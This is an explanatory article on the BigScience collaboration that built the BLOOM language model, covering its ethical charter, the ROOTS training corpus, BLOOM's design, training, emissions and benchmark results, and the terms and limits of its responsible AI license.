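# The BigScience workshop: the BLOOM language model, its open release and its responsible AI license

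## How BigScience was organized and what its ethical charter asked

BigScience was an open research collaboration that ran in 2021 and 2022 and produced BLOOM, a large language model with 176 billion parameters. Hundreds of researchers contributed without pay from the project, the company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and a French public supercomputer supplied the computing power. The collaborators assembled their own training text, a 1.6-terabyte collection called ROOTS that covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages. They also wrote an ethical charter to guide their own work and a license that lets anyone download BLOOM but forbids certain uses.

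### Language models and who could build them in 2021

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are called tokens, and a token is often a word or part of one. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the task as a product. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T,

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where each factor is the model's estimate of how likely one token is, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine those estimates. A large enough model that does this well can also translate, summarize or answer questions when a user describes the task in ordinary words, with no further training.

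In 2021, few people outside large companies had the weights of a very large language model, which let the holder run, study and alter it. Developers kept building bigger models because performance tended to improve with size. Le Scao and colleagues write that only well-resourced organizations could afford to do this, and that most of them had until recently not released their models publicly. Most of the models were also trained mainly on English text. Le Scao and colleagues name only one non-corporate group outside China that was developing large language models before BigScience began, the non-profit research collective EleutherAI.

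Some critics doubted that anyone should be building such models at this pace. The best-known critique, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, argued that ever-larger models carried environmental and financial costs and learned from more web text than anyone could document. The parrot of the title is a model that strings together plausible language without understanding it. The organizers' retrospective, *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), places the start of the project a few months after this critique drew attention to the risks of treating size as the main route to better systems. McMillan-Major and Mitchell then joined the project. They are among BLOOM's major contributors, and both worked on the dataset and on the project's broader impacts.

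The organizers adopted much of the critique's advice on method. They chose languages and text sources deliberately instead of following the usual practice of taking whatever the web offered. They also set up work on data governance, fairness and carbon footprint, and Akiki and colleagues say they wanted to avoid a "train first, ask questions later" approach. However, they aimed from the start for a model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. They reasoned that companies were already training such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might hurt. That is a coherent response to the complaint about secrecy, but it does little to address the objection that scale itself is the problem.

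### From a compute grant to 30 working groups

The project grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the agency behind France's national supercomputers, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the center that operates one of them, Jean Zay. They discussed what AI researchers might do with a machine of nearly 2,700 GPUs, the processors used to train neural networks, and soon settled on a very large language model. The application for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. GENCI awarded the grant, which Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) values at an estimated €3 million. The core group of Hugging Face staff and French language-processing researchers quickly opened the project to others.

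Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where developers share models and datasets and where BLOOM's weights can be downloaded. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) and promised that the platform would stay open to models and hardware from every maker. The sale had not closed by late October. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia expected it to close in the first half of 2027, and Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI.

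The BigScience organizers sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations and then issued an open call that drew around 1,000 people, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects. The early invitations went to grassroots organizations, advocacy groups, national libraries and universities while the goals were still under discussion. Akiki and colleagues explain the timing as a guard against "helicopter research", in which a few well-funded institutions develop resources for other people's languages and keep the direction and ownership for themselves.

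BigScience's ten proposed working groups grew to 30. A few chairs organized each group around one part of the work, such as tokenization, engineering, data sourcing or evaluation. Members could join several groups and start new ones. They talked mostly on Hugging Face's Slack, kept their working documents in a shared folder that everyone could read, and settled many technical questions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The chairs held a joint call every two weeks. A few groups worked on things BLOOM did not need, such as biomedical and historical texts. The organizers welcomed this because they wanted the project to benefit volunteers' own research.

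Counts of participants differ a lot. More than 1,200 people registered and got access to the project's channels. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, and mapped 308 of these contributors to 38 countries of residence. Other sources give larger country counts (50 in the project's charter, 66 in Linåker and colleagues, and more than 70 in Hugging Face's launch announcement), which seem to use a looser definition of membership. None of those three sources explains who qualified, so 38 is the safest country count for people who demonstrably contributed to the released work.

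The project's length depends on when one starts counting. Hugging Face's "year of work" roughly matches the period from the public launch in May 2021 to the closing workshop on 27 May 2022. The year and a half given by Akiki and colleagues fits the longer period from January 2021 to BLOOM's release in July 2022.

### The ethical charter

BigScience's ethical charter separates five intrinsic values, which are worth having for their own sake, from four extrinsic values, which serve as means and which the project could later replace.

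| Intrinsic value | What it covers | Extrinsic value that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Equal access to the project's results without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Interdisciplinarity |
| Diversity | Collaborators from many countries, fields and kinds of institution | Multilingualism |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can repeat the experiments and check the conclusions | Transparency |
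| Openness | AI researchers anywhere can join, and the results come out openly | Accessibility |
| Responsibility | Contributors answer for the social and environmental effects of their work | None |

Some of the charter's commitments are concrete. Under multilingualism, BigScience set the immediate goal of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages, and under responsibility it promised tools to monitor and lower energy use. The charter designates a means of achieving each of the five values except responsibility.

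In *Social Context of LLMs*, three of the organizers, Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), describe how they developed the charter. They found virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology a poor fit because each works toward a unified definition of values, which contributors from many cultures would not share. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which differing values can coexist and balance each other even when they conflict. In practice, this meant deciding by consensus, which they distinguish from unanimity, and continuing each discussion until the group had dealt with every major objection. Open-source software projects had long worked in much the same way without drawing on Confucian ideas, so it is hard to tell how much the philosophy added.

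Drafting the charter took months of meetings every two weeks, with written comments in between. Few people took part until there was a first draft to debate. Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision, and the participants then adopted the charter through a questionnaire. Akiki and colleagues concede that the questionnaire left less room for nuance, but it reached collaborators who had no time for the debates.

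The charter had only moral force over BigScience's collaborators. It holds members accountable both individually and as a group, and it gives anyone who disagrees with a value the right to object "at appropriate times and places". It specifies no penalty and no body to hear complaints. BigScience adapted a separate code of conduct for behavior between participants from the Contributor Covenant, a standard text among open-source projects. The code's guidelines were inspired by the enforcement ladder of the software organization Mozilla. The charter leaves outsiders' use of the model to the license and the model card, the document that describes a model and its limits.

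The charter was also supposed to shape the project's later documents, and its influence on a decision is easiest to trace in the case of openness. The charter promises to release the future model "on an open basis, taking into account the risks". It also describes the results as made by the research community for the research community, so the organizers could have kept their word by giving the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Instead, they let anyone who accepts the license download BLOOM. According to another article in their series for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, language communities should be able to examine the model after the workshop ended, wherever they were and whatever their affiliation, and responsibility called for mechanisms to minimize misuse. The organizers therefore widened access to make it inclusive and attached conditions to make it responsible. It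 is doubtful that they needed a charter to reach this decision, since openness, inclusion and responsibility were already in the grant application.

### Who did the work

Akiki and colleagues are proud of the scale of the collaboration, which they believe had no precedent in machine learning, and of its results beyond BLOOM and ROOTS. They count at least 16 further papers and the follow-up projects BigCode and BigLAM. Some 30 legal scholars also produced a guide to the rules on data and AI in nine jurisdictions during a week-long event with New York University. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that a team that only wanted a multilingual model could have managed with some of the modeling groups, the engineering group and an existing web corpus to filter. Most of the other groups existed to serve the project's social and scientific aims.

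BigScience's slot on the Jean Zay supercomputer fixed the date by which the corpus had to be ready, so the groups did much of the data work in parallel, "with more or less success". Ideally, the data governance group would have finished its rules before anyone looked for sources, and the sourcing would have come before the cleaning and analysis.

BigScience never became a legal entity, mainly because setting one up would have taken too long, so it could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees. The informal structure helped people in industry, who could often join without formal approval from their managers, but it kept out some companies with cautious legal departments. People contributed because they believed in the cause, wanted training, or wanted to add the project to their résumés, and they fit the work around their other deadlines. When a milestone was in danger,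 Hugging Face assigned its own staff to it. Two of its employees served as program managers, one full-time and one part-time, and Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without the company's resources.

Linåker and colleagues report that between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full time and that most Hugging Face employees took part in some way. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Jernite and colleagues describe decision-making more mildly, saying that when a discussion stalled, as happened in a few cases, participants would ask another core organizer to decide. The two accounts are compatible, and together they describe a consensus process in which Hugging Face could settle disagreements.

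The largest group of participants came from the United States, although the project began in France and aimed to be multilingual. In a closing survey, most respondents were computer scientists who had worked mainly with other computer scientists. They rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. Some disliked the dominance of English or had trouble getting oriented after joining late, and most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, earlier entry and more funding. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up. But only 24 people answered, about 2% of those registered, and they were probably among the more committed, so their complaints deserve more weight than their praise.

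Other open model projects assign authority differently. Linåker and colleagues sort the projects they studied into five types and class BigScience as a grassroots project with a company sponsor. Meta developed its Llama models internally and involved few outsiders before release. In OpenGPT-X, ten German organizations divided the work into packages under a grant agreement. AI Singapore, which is based at a university, requires contracts for most outside contributions. EleutherAI is closer to BigScience, but its core team controls the software libraries that thousands of people depend on, while volunteers run their own projects.

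An EleutherAI developer told the interviewers that BigScience "was done by committee" and that this had taken a lot of work and time. EleutherAI works differently, and one of the study's four authors is employed by Hugging Face, so both sides have some stake in the comparison. But survey respondents also wanted more steering, and the organizers themselves described trouble with planning. Aya, a multilingual project from the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, attracted more than 3,000 contributors under more central control. Volunteers could shape the project's direction and take on leadership roles, while the sponsor's staff set the structure, pace and deadlines.

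## How the ROOTS dataset and BLOOM were built, and how BLOOM performed

BigScience's volunteers had more influence over ROOTS, the training dataset, than over BLOOM itself. They chose the dataset's languages, found most of its sources and set the rules for cleaning it. The smaller group that designed BLOOM kept its architecture close to that of earlier large models.

### Languages and sources

The data groups started with eight of the world's most spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. They then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family of African languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources and guide its processing. Le Scao and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors that enter a corpus when software sorts text by language and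 nobody on the team can read the result.

The final list of languages depended on who took part. It includes Chitumbuka and Fon but not Russian, German or Japanese, so the project missed its charter's goal of covering the 20 most spoken languages. The total of 46 counts simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

Participants found 252 sources, at least 21 for each language category, largely in hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team collected text from these and other sources. Volunteers proposed 456 websites to widen the corpus's geographical range, and adding the home pages of catalogued sources brought the total to 614 distinct domains. The team took the pages from snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, and recovered text from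 539 of the domains.

Computer code, mostly from GitHub, makes up about 11% of ROOTS. Because of a bug, the team kept only GitHub files under GPL licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code on the same terms. The GitHub portion lacks code under more permissive licenses. Almost a third of the code is near-duplicates, which the check for exact copies missed.

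The remaining 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl's February 2021 snapshot. The organizers preferred sources that people had selected, but these left them about a third short of the text their computing budget required. They also thought that leaving out general web text would make BLOOM hard to compare with earlier models. Web text makes up more than 38% of ROOTS, because the selected sources also include hand-picked websites and WuDao, a large Chinese web corpus.

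The finished corpus is divided very unevenly among languages. English accounts for about 485 gigabytes, or 30%, and English, simplified Chinese, French and Spanish together make up 70%. The 21 Niger-Congo languages together have about 0.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the English text. One of them, Chitumbuka, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Le Scao and colleagues warn that byte counts overstate the amount of text in non-Latin scripts, whose characters take more bytes to store. This does little to explain the gap between English and the Niger-Congo languages, because those languages are also mostly written in Latin letters.

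### Filtering and personal data

The team defined high-quality text as text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar. To filter OSCAR, they measured each page's length, how repetitive it was, and its proportions of special characters, common function words and words typical of pornographic spam. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly and can indicate that the text is not natural language. Fluent speakers set the cutoffs for each language with a tool that showed which pages a given cutoff would remove. The filters discarded 17% of the English pages, 5% of the Basque and 49% of the Bengali.

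The organizers found speakers to set these thresholds for only 13 languages, none of them in the Niger-Congo family, and used text from OSCAR, the web crawl, only in those 13. This kept out badly filtered text, but OSCAR therefore added nothing to the languages with the least data.

Repeated text can lower a model's performance and make it more likely to memorize passages, so the team also searched OSCAR for duplicates. They first compared compact fingerprints of whole pages, which identified about 0.7% of documents as near-copies. This method produced false matches among long documents, so in those over 6,000 characters they looked for long shared passages instead. On average, about 22% of the data by size was duplicated.

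The privacy group used search patterns to redact email addresses, phone and card numbers, social media handles and IP addresses, but the patterns did not cover names or street addresses. Laurençon and colleagues concede that the redaction was far from exhaustive. The group applied it only to OSCAR, which it judged the riskiest source, and not to the hand-picked websites, which also came from Common Crawl.

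### The planned network of data custodians

The data governance group wanted to give the people and institutions behind the text a lasting say over its use. It designed an international network in which custodians would host data under formal agreements with its providers that specified what users could do with it. Local hosts could then apply local knowledge and law. There was too little time between the project's start and BLOOM's training to set up the network.

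The team carried out parts of the plan. They asked some providers for explicit permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large corpus of scientific papers. They kept the sources separate until the final stages of processing so that they could trace each one and decide individually on its release. But they had almost no way to identify the people who wrote the crawled pages and ask for their consent.

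BigScience could redistribute only 223 of the 498 components of ROOTS because of licenses, privacy risks and agreements with data custodians. Users must commit to the ethical charter to access these components, and researchers who need the rest can apply to join projects that analyze the full corpus. Outsiders therefore cannot download all of BLOOM's training data or repeat its training exactly, which falls short of the charter's aim of reproducibility. I think withholding the rest was the better choice, because publishing it would have meant ignoring the terms on which some custodians had shared their data.

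### BLOOM's design

BLOOM predicts each token from up to 2,048 preceding ones. Its network has 70 layers, and its vocabulary has 250,680 items. GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, an English-focused model close to BLOOM's size, used a tokenizer built for English, which tends to break words in other languages into many pieces. BigScience built its own tokenizer and compared it with ones made for single languages, aiming to use at most about 10% more tokens per word than they did. It used fewer tokens per word than the French tokenizer (1.17 against 1.30) and matched the English one, but missed the target in Arabic (1.34 against 1.16).

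A language model also needs information about word order. In each layer, components called attention heads compute a score for how much each earlier token should contribute to the current one. Many models add position information to the tokens before the first layer. BLOOM instead uses a method called ALiBi, which lowers the score as the distance between two tokens grows:

adjusted score = original score − m × distance.

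The slope m ranges from about 0.95 to 1/256 across the 112 heads in a layer, so some heads give most weight to nearby words while others draw on distant ones. In BigScience's trials on models with 1.3 billion parameters, ALiBi made training smoother and gave better results than two common alternatives. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that such findings may not carry over to a model more than 100 times larger.

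In a larger trial, the team trained a model with 104 billion parameters and saw sudden jumps in prediction error from which the model did not recover. Restarting from an earlier saved copy usually led to another failure later. The team suspected the number format, float16, which stores each number in 16 bits and covers a narrow range, so large values can overflow. For BLOOM they switched to bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a much wider range with less precision, and kept sensitive calculations in 32 bits.

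The final training run had only one jump in error, and BLOOM recovered quickly. Le Scao and colleagues credit the new number format, bfloat16. They had also added a normalization step that steadied training but slightly hurt performance on tasks given without examples, and they later wondered whether bfloat16 had made the step unnecessary.

### The training run

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 1,082,990 GPU hours. Le Scao and colleagues give the duration as about 3.5 months. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives 118 days, or almost four months, which fits the GPU hours better. The engineers ran several copies of the model on different slices of data and split each copy across many GPUs, both by layer and within layers. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare machines took over and the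 system saved its progress every three hours.

ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens. While BLOOM was being trained, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published research showing that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. BigScience responded by training BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion. That is about 2 tokens for each of BLOOM's 176 billion parameters, compared with the roughly 20 that the research recommended.

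At that ratio, a model of BLOOM's size would have needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times what ROOTS held. The computation needed for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the same amount could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. That model would probably have performed better and been much cheaper to run, but it would still have needed three times as much text as ROOTS held. BigScience had chosen its scale before this advice appeared, and by then the volunteers could hardly have tripled a corpus they had selected largely by hand.

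### Carbon footprint

Generating the electricity that the GPUs used for training emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Multiplying the GPU hours by each chip's rated power of 400 watts gives 433,196 kilowatt-hours. France's largely nuclear grid emits about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, which brings the total to 24.7 tonnes. The energy figure is an upper estimate for the GPUs alone, since it assumes that they always drew their full rated power.

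Le Scao and colleagues also give a broader total of 81 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues estimated it at 50.5 tonnes in their 2022 preprint and kept that figure in the 2023 journal version.

| Source of emissions (tonnes) | Le Scao and colleagues | Luccioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Making the equipment | 11 | 11.2 |
| Electricity for the computation | 25 | 24.7 |
| Idle equipment and supporting infrastructure | 45 | 14.6 |
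| Total | 81 | 50.5 |

Almost all of the difference comes from idle equipment and infrastructure. Luccioni and colleagues measured 91 kilowatts of power drawn by cooling, networks, storage and waiting servers when no training was running, which comes to 256,646 kilowatt-hours over the run. Their total of 50.5 tonnes is better supported than the 45 tonnes given by Le Scao and colleagues, who do not explain how they reached that figure. Le Scao and colleagues repeated it in 2024, even though Luccioni is a co-author of both papers.

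The training location affected BLOOM's emissions more than the efficiency of the run did. BLOOM used more electricity than OPT-175B (433 megawatt-hours against 324) but caused about a third of the emissions. At the US average carbon intensity of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, which Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) uses to compare models, BLOOM's electricity would have produced about 167 tonnes. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM because its method uses different assumptions about the location and electricity supply.

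The final run produced only part of the project's carbon emissions. Luccioni and colleagues estimate about 124 tonnes for the whole workshop, including all experiments, equipment and idle power. Electricity for the 104-billion-parameter trials accounted for 15 of those tonnes. For 18 days, they also monitored a copy of BLOOM that answered users' requests from a US data center. It caused about 19 kilograms of emissions a day, and roughly three-quarters of its energy went into keeping the model loaded in memory.

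### Results in 2022

BLOOM's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Le Scao and colleagues wrote their test prompts in advance and did not adjust them to suit the model, because they wanted to measure the results a new user would get. Some prompts contained only the task, and others added one worked example.

On SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, BLOOM generally scored lower than OPT-175B when the prompt contained no example. With one example, BLOOM scored higher on four tasks and matched OPT-175B on the rest. Le Scao and colleagues take this as a sign that training on many languages did not limit BLOOM's performance in English. The evidence is weak, because both models' average scores were close to chance on most of the tasks.

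HELM, a broader set of English tests from Stanford, gave a less favorable result. Given five worked examples, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than OPT and newer English models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. I would give HELM more weight, since it covered more tasks and people outside BigScience ran it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, BLOOM solved 15.5% on one try, compared with 15.4% for EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 28.8% for OpenAI's Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model specialized in code.

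BLOOM was more impressive at translation. The table compares its scores on Flores-101, a multilingual test set, with those of a small version of M2M-100, a model Meta built specifically for translation. BLOOM was given one example translation in its prompt. The scores measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Direction | BLOOM | M2M-100 (615 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
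| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Swahili to Yoruba | 1.3 | 1.3 |

BLOOM's failure to translate between Swahili and Yoruba seems to come mostly from Yoruba, since it translated Swahili into English well. ROOTS has about 90 megabytes of Yoruba and 236 of Swahili. In a separate test, simple classifiers used to predict grammatical features from BLOOM's internal states also did badly on Yoruba, scoring 0.36, below the 0.43 for random guessing. By contrast, BLOOM could translate from Galician, which is not among its training languages but closely resembles Portuguese.

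BLOOM often kept writing after it had finished a translation, because the base model had learned to continue text rather than stop when a task was complete. On a set of English–French dialogues, cutting off the surplus text raised its score for translating into French from 5.7 to 37.6.

BigScience addressed this kind of weakness with BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further on tasks written out as instructions. The tasks were of 16 kinds and came from 83 datasets in 46 languages. The further training used 13 billion tokens, under 4% of the original amount, and the gains leveled off after 1 to 6 billion. When given no examples, BLOOM had scored near chance on multilingual tests of inference, pronoun resolution and sentence completion. BLOOMZ did much better on all of them, although its further training had not included those tasks. It did not improve at programming, solving 12.1% of the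 HumanEval problems on one try.

The bias test used pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, one of them expressing a stereotype. BLOOM had to pick the more likely or realistic sentence, and a score of 50% would mean no overall preference. It scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French, which Le Scao and colleagues read as a sign of limited bias. But a model that could not do the task would also score about 50%, and BLOOM was near chance on many other tasks. The test covered only two of BLOOM's languages, and the team had adapted it from one designed for a different type of model. On HELM, BLOOM was among the better models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average in English.

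### What BigScience released, and later public models

BigScience released BLOOM's weights in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, along with BLOOMZ. It released the weights under its responsible AI license and the source code under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source license. The team also published its data-processing tools, collection of prompts and log of training problems, so outside researchers could study nearly every stage of the work.

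Two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing center released Apertus in 2025. It has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, which is over 200 tokens per parameter for the largest version. Its developers published the scripts for rebuilding the training data and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling.

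## What the BigScience RAIL license permits, forbids and can enforce

BigScience (2022) released BLOOM's weights under a license dated 19 May 2022. It lets people use, modify, share and sell the model without paying a fee, but it forbids 13 kinds of use. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

### How BigScience came to use a RAIL

RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces the first proposal to 2018. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, gives 2019 as its founding date in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The group defines a RAIL as a license that restricts how people use the licensed work and requires anyone who redistributes it to keep at least the same restrictions.

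The legal framework came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, a 2020 paper that Contractor, McDuff and colleagues presented at a conference in 2022. Developers who worried about misuse could point users to ethical guidelines, which nobody could enforce, or hold their work back, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2. Contractor and colleagues proposed using intellectual property law instead, because a copyright owner can let others use a work subject to conditions on how they use it.

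They showed how to derive such conditions from existing documents. They turned an ethical declaration against using AI to damage reputations into a ban on imitating a person's likeness or voice for that purpose. They also used the technical description of a weather model, trained only on data from the northeastern United States, to write a ban on using the model to forecast weather anywhere else.

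Danish Contractor also worked on BigScience's release. The organizers first considered forbidding commercial use but, according to Jernite and colleagues, struggled to define it and found that whether an application was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than its other features. A charity, for example, can spread dangerous medical advice.

### What the license grants and requires

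The RAIL's use restrictions cover BLOOM's weights, including copies saved during training, but not ROOTS or the source code, which is under Apache 2.0. A developer who used BigScience's code to train a new model from scratch on other text would not have to follow the 13 restrictions.

Paragraph 2 gives every user a free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright license to copy, modify and distribute BLOOM. Paragraph 3 adds a license to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions. A user who sues anyone, claiming that BLOOM infringes a patent, loses the patent license.

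The restrictions apply to BLOOM and to every "derivative of the model". Derivatives include modified copies of BLOOM and any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, internal activations or output. If a developer has BLOOM write 100,000 answers and trains a different model to imitate them, the new model is a derivative even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights. But because the definition depends on purpose, a developer who included some BLOOM-written text in a large corpus without trying to imitate BLOOM could argue that the resulting model is not a derivative.

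The license also defines distribution broadly, to include offering BLOOM through a website or an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. A company that offers BLOOM this way therefore has a distributor's duties even if it keeps the weights on its own servers.

Under paragraph 4, distributors must include the use restrictions in their own agreements "as an enforceable provision" and tell later users about them. They must also supply a copy of the license, mark the files they have changed and keep existing copyright notices. Beyond these conditions, they can choose their own terms, including commercial ones. Under paragraph 5, they must require all their users to comply with the restrictions.

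BigScience claims no rights in the text that BLOOM produces. Paragraph 6 makes users accountable for that text and forbids them to use it in ways that violate the license, so the restrictions still apply after they stop running the model. BigScience gives no warranty and accepts almost no liability for damage.

Paragraph 7 gives the licensor the right to restrict use that violates the license, "remotely or otherwise", and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right to restrict use remotely has little practical effect when people can download the model. BigCode, the follow-up project for code models, explains in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its models have no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, although a company hosting one can revoke a customer's access.

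An earlier sample license by Contractor and colleagues lets the licensor end the agreement after a forbidden use, demand the return or destruction of all copies, and post a notice of the violation for a year. BigScience's license has no such clause. But its copyright grant is "subject to the terms and conditions", so a licensor could argue that a user who breaks them has no permission to copy the model and is infringing copyright.

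### The 13 forbidden uses

An attachment lists the restrictions under the letters (a) to (m). The grouping below is by subject.

| Subject | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Illegal acts and harm to individuals | (a) breaking any applicable law; (b) exploiting or harming minors; (d) producing or spreading personal information that could help someone harm an individual; (f) defaming, disparaging or harassing others |
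| Deception | (c) producing or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others; (e) producing or spreading content without stating clearly that a machine generated it; (g) impersonating others |
| Discrimination and manipulation | (i) discriminating against or harming people because of their social behavior or their known or predicted personality; (j) exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behavior in a way likely to cause harm; (k) discriminating on legally protected grounds |
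| High-stakes decisions | (h) fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations; (l) giving medical advice or interpreting medical results; (m) producing information for use in the justice system, law enforcement, immigration or asylum |

Jernite and colleagues name the list's sources only in general terms: the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and planned regulation such as the EU's AI Act. Of these, the list most clearly resembles the AI Act. Restriction (j) closely follows Article 5 of the European Commission's 2021 draft, which banned AI systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities, and restriction (i) resembles the same article's ban on scoring people by their social behavior.

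Restriction (m) covers areas that Annex III of the draft classed as high-risk. The license is stricter than the draft here, because the draft would have allowed high-risk systems under conditions such as human oversight. The license has no specific restriction for hiring or education, which the draft also classed as high-risk, so only its general bans, such as those on discrimination and automated decisions, apply to them.

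The license's preamble also bases some restrictions on the limitations described in the model card. The ban on medical advice is probably one of these restrictions, because the danger comes more from BLOOM's errors than from the user's motives. The ethical charter's influence on individual restrictions is harder to identify.

McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and found that almost all the licenses address discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts. BigScience's list is unusual mainly because it has no clause on weapons, whereas Meta's license for Llama 2 forbids deploying them. A lawful military use of BLOOM would violate the license only if it fell under another restriction.

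### One model and three customers

Suppose a firm fine-tunes BLOOM to answer questions in French and Arabic and sells access through an API. Paragraph 5 allows fine-tuning, and the resulting model is a derivative of BLOOM. The firm does not have to publish its modified weights. But selling access counts as distribution, so the firm must include the 13 restrictions in its customer contracts and tell customers that the restrictions apply to them. It should also give customers a copy of the license, although the text leaves some doubt about whether people who only use an API are "recipients" of the model.

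The first customer is a retailer that wants a chatbot for its website. The license permits this, but restriction (e) requires that shoppers be told a machine writes the answers. The shoppers are users too, so the retailer has to include the restrictions in its website's terms. If the chatbot also denied shoppers refunds they were legally entitled to, with no employee involved, the retailer would violate restriction (h).

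A clinic wants to use the model to interpret blood tests. Restriction (l) forbids this, even if a doctor checks the answer. The firm cannot waive the restriction, because its contract must include it. The clinic could still use the model to draft appointment reminders, as long as it disclosed that a machine had written them.

The last customer is an asylum office. Restriction (m) covers any information produced for use in asylum processes, though the example it gives is predicting crime or fraud. Read literally, it would forbid the office from using the model even to translate an applicant's statement. The firm must inform the office of the restriction and require it to comply. The license does not require anyone to report a violation to BigScience.

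### The versions for other models

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether the model was open and whether they could redistribute it. In August 2022, the RAIL Initiative introduced the name OpenRAIL for licenses that allow free use and redistribution as long as the behavioral restrictions stay in place. It kept the name RAIL for licenses that add other limits, such as Meta's research-only license for OPT-175B. A letter after the name shows whether the restrictions apply to data (D), an application (A), a model (M) or source code (S).

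The RAIL Initiative and BigScience then adapted BLOOM's license for any AI model. The initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the two texts as almost the same. The main change was the phrase "information and/or content", which made the restrictions also fit models that produce images or other media. The image generator Stable Diffusion used another adaptation of BLOOM's license, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M.

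For its interim license, version 0.1, BigCode rewrote the preamble for code models, licensed source code separately under Apache 2.0, dropped the duty to try to use the latest version, and added a ban on generating or spreading malware. It kept the disclosure rule, so a company that builds a coding assistant on a BigCode model must make clear to its users that a model generates the code.

### Unclear terms and competing aims

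A researcher posting as murawaki made an early complaint about the disclosure rule in the discussion thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. The researcher works on linguistic steganography, the practice of hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text. The technique could help people evade censorship, but labeling the text as machine-generated would defeat the purpose. The researcher feared that the clause would threaten the whole field if other licenses adopted it. BigScience thanked murawaki and promised to discuss the point with other members, but did not answer the objection in the thread.

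Other restrictions are also very broad. Taken literally, the ban on disparaging others would cover a harsh book review. Contractor and colleagues had recognized the danger of vague wording. They cite the license of the data format JSON, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and remark that most users can persuade themselves they comply. BigScience's list is far more specific, but this also creates more cases in which a rule forbids something harmless.

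The RAIL Initiative advises anyone with a harmless but forbidden use to contact the licensor, who may grant special permission. This could work for a company that licenses its own model, but it is unclear who could give permission for BLOOM on behalf of all the BigScience participants.

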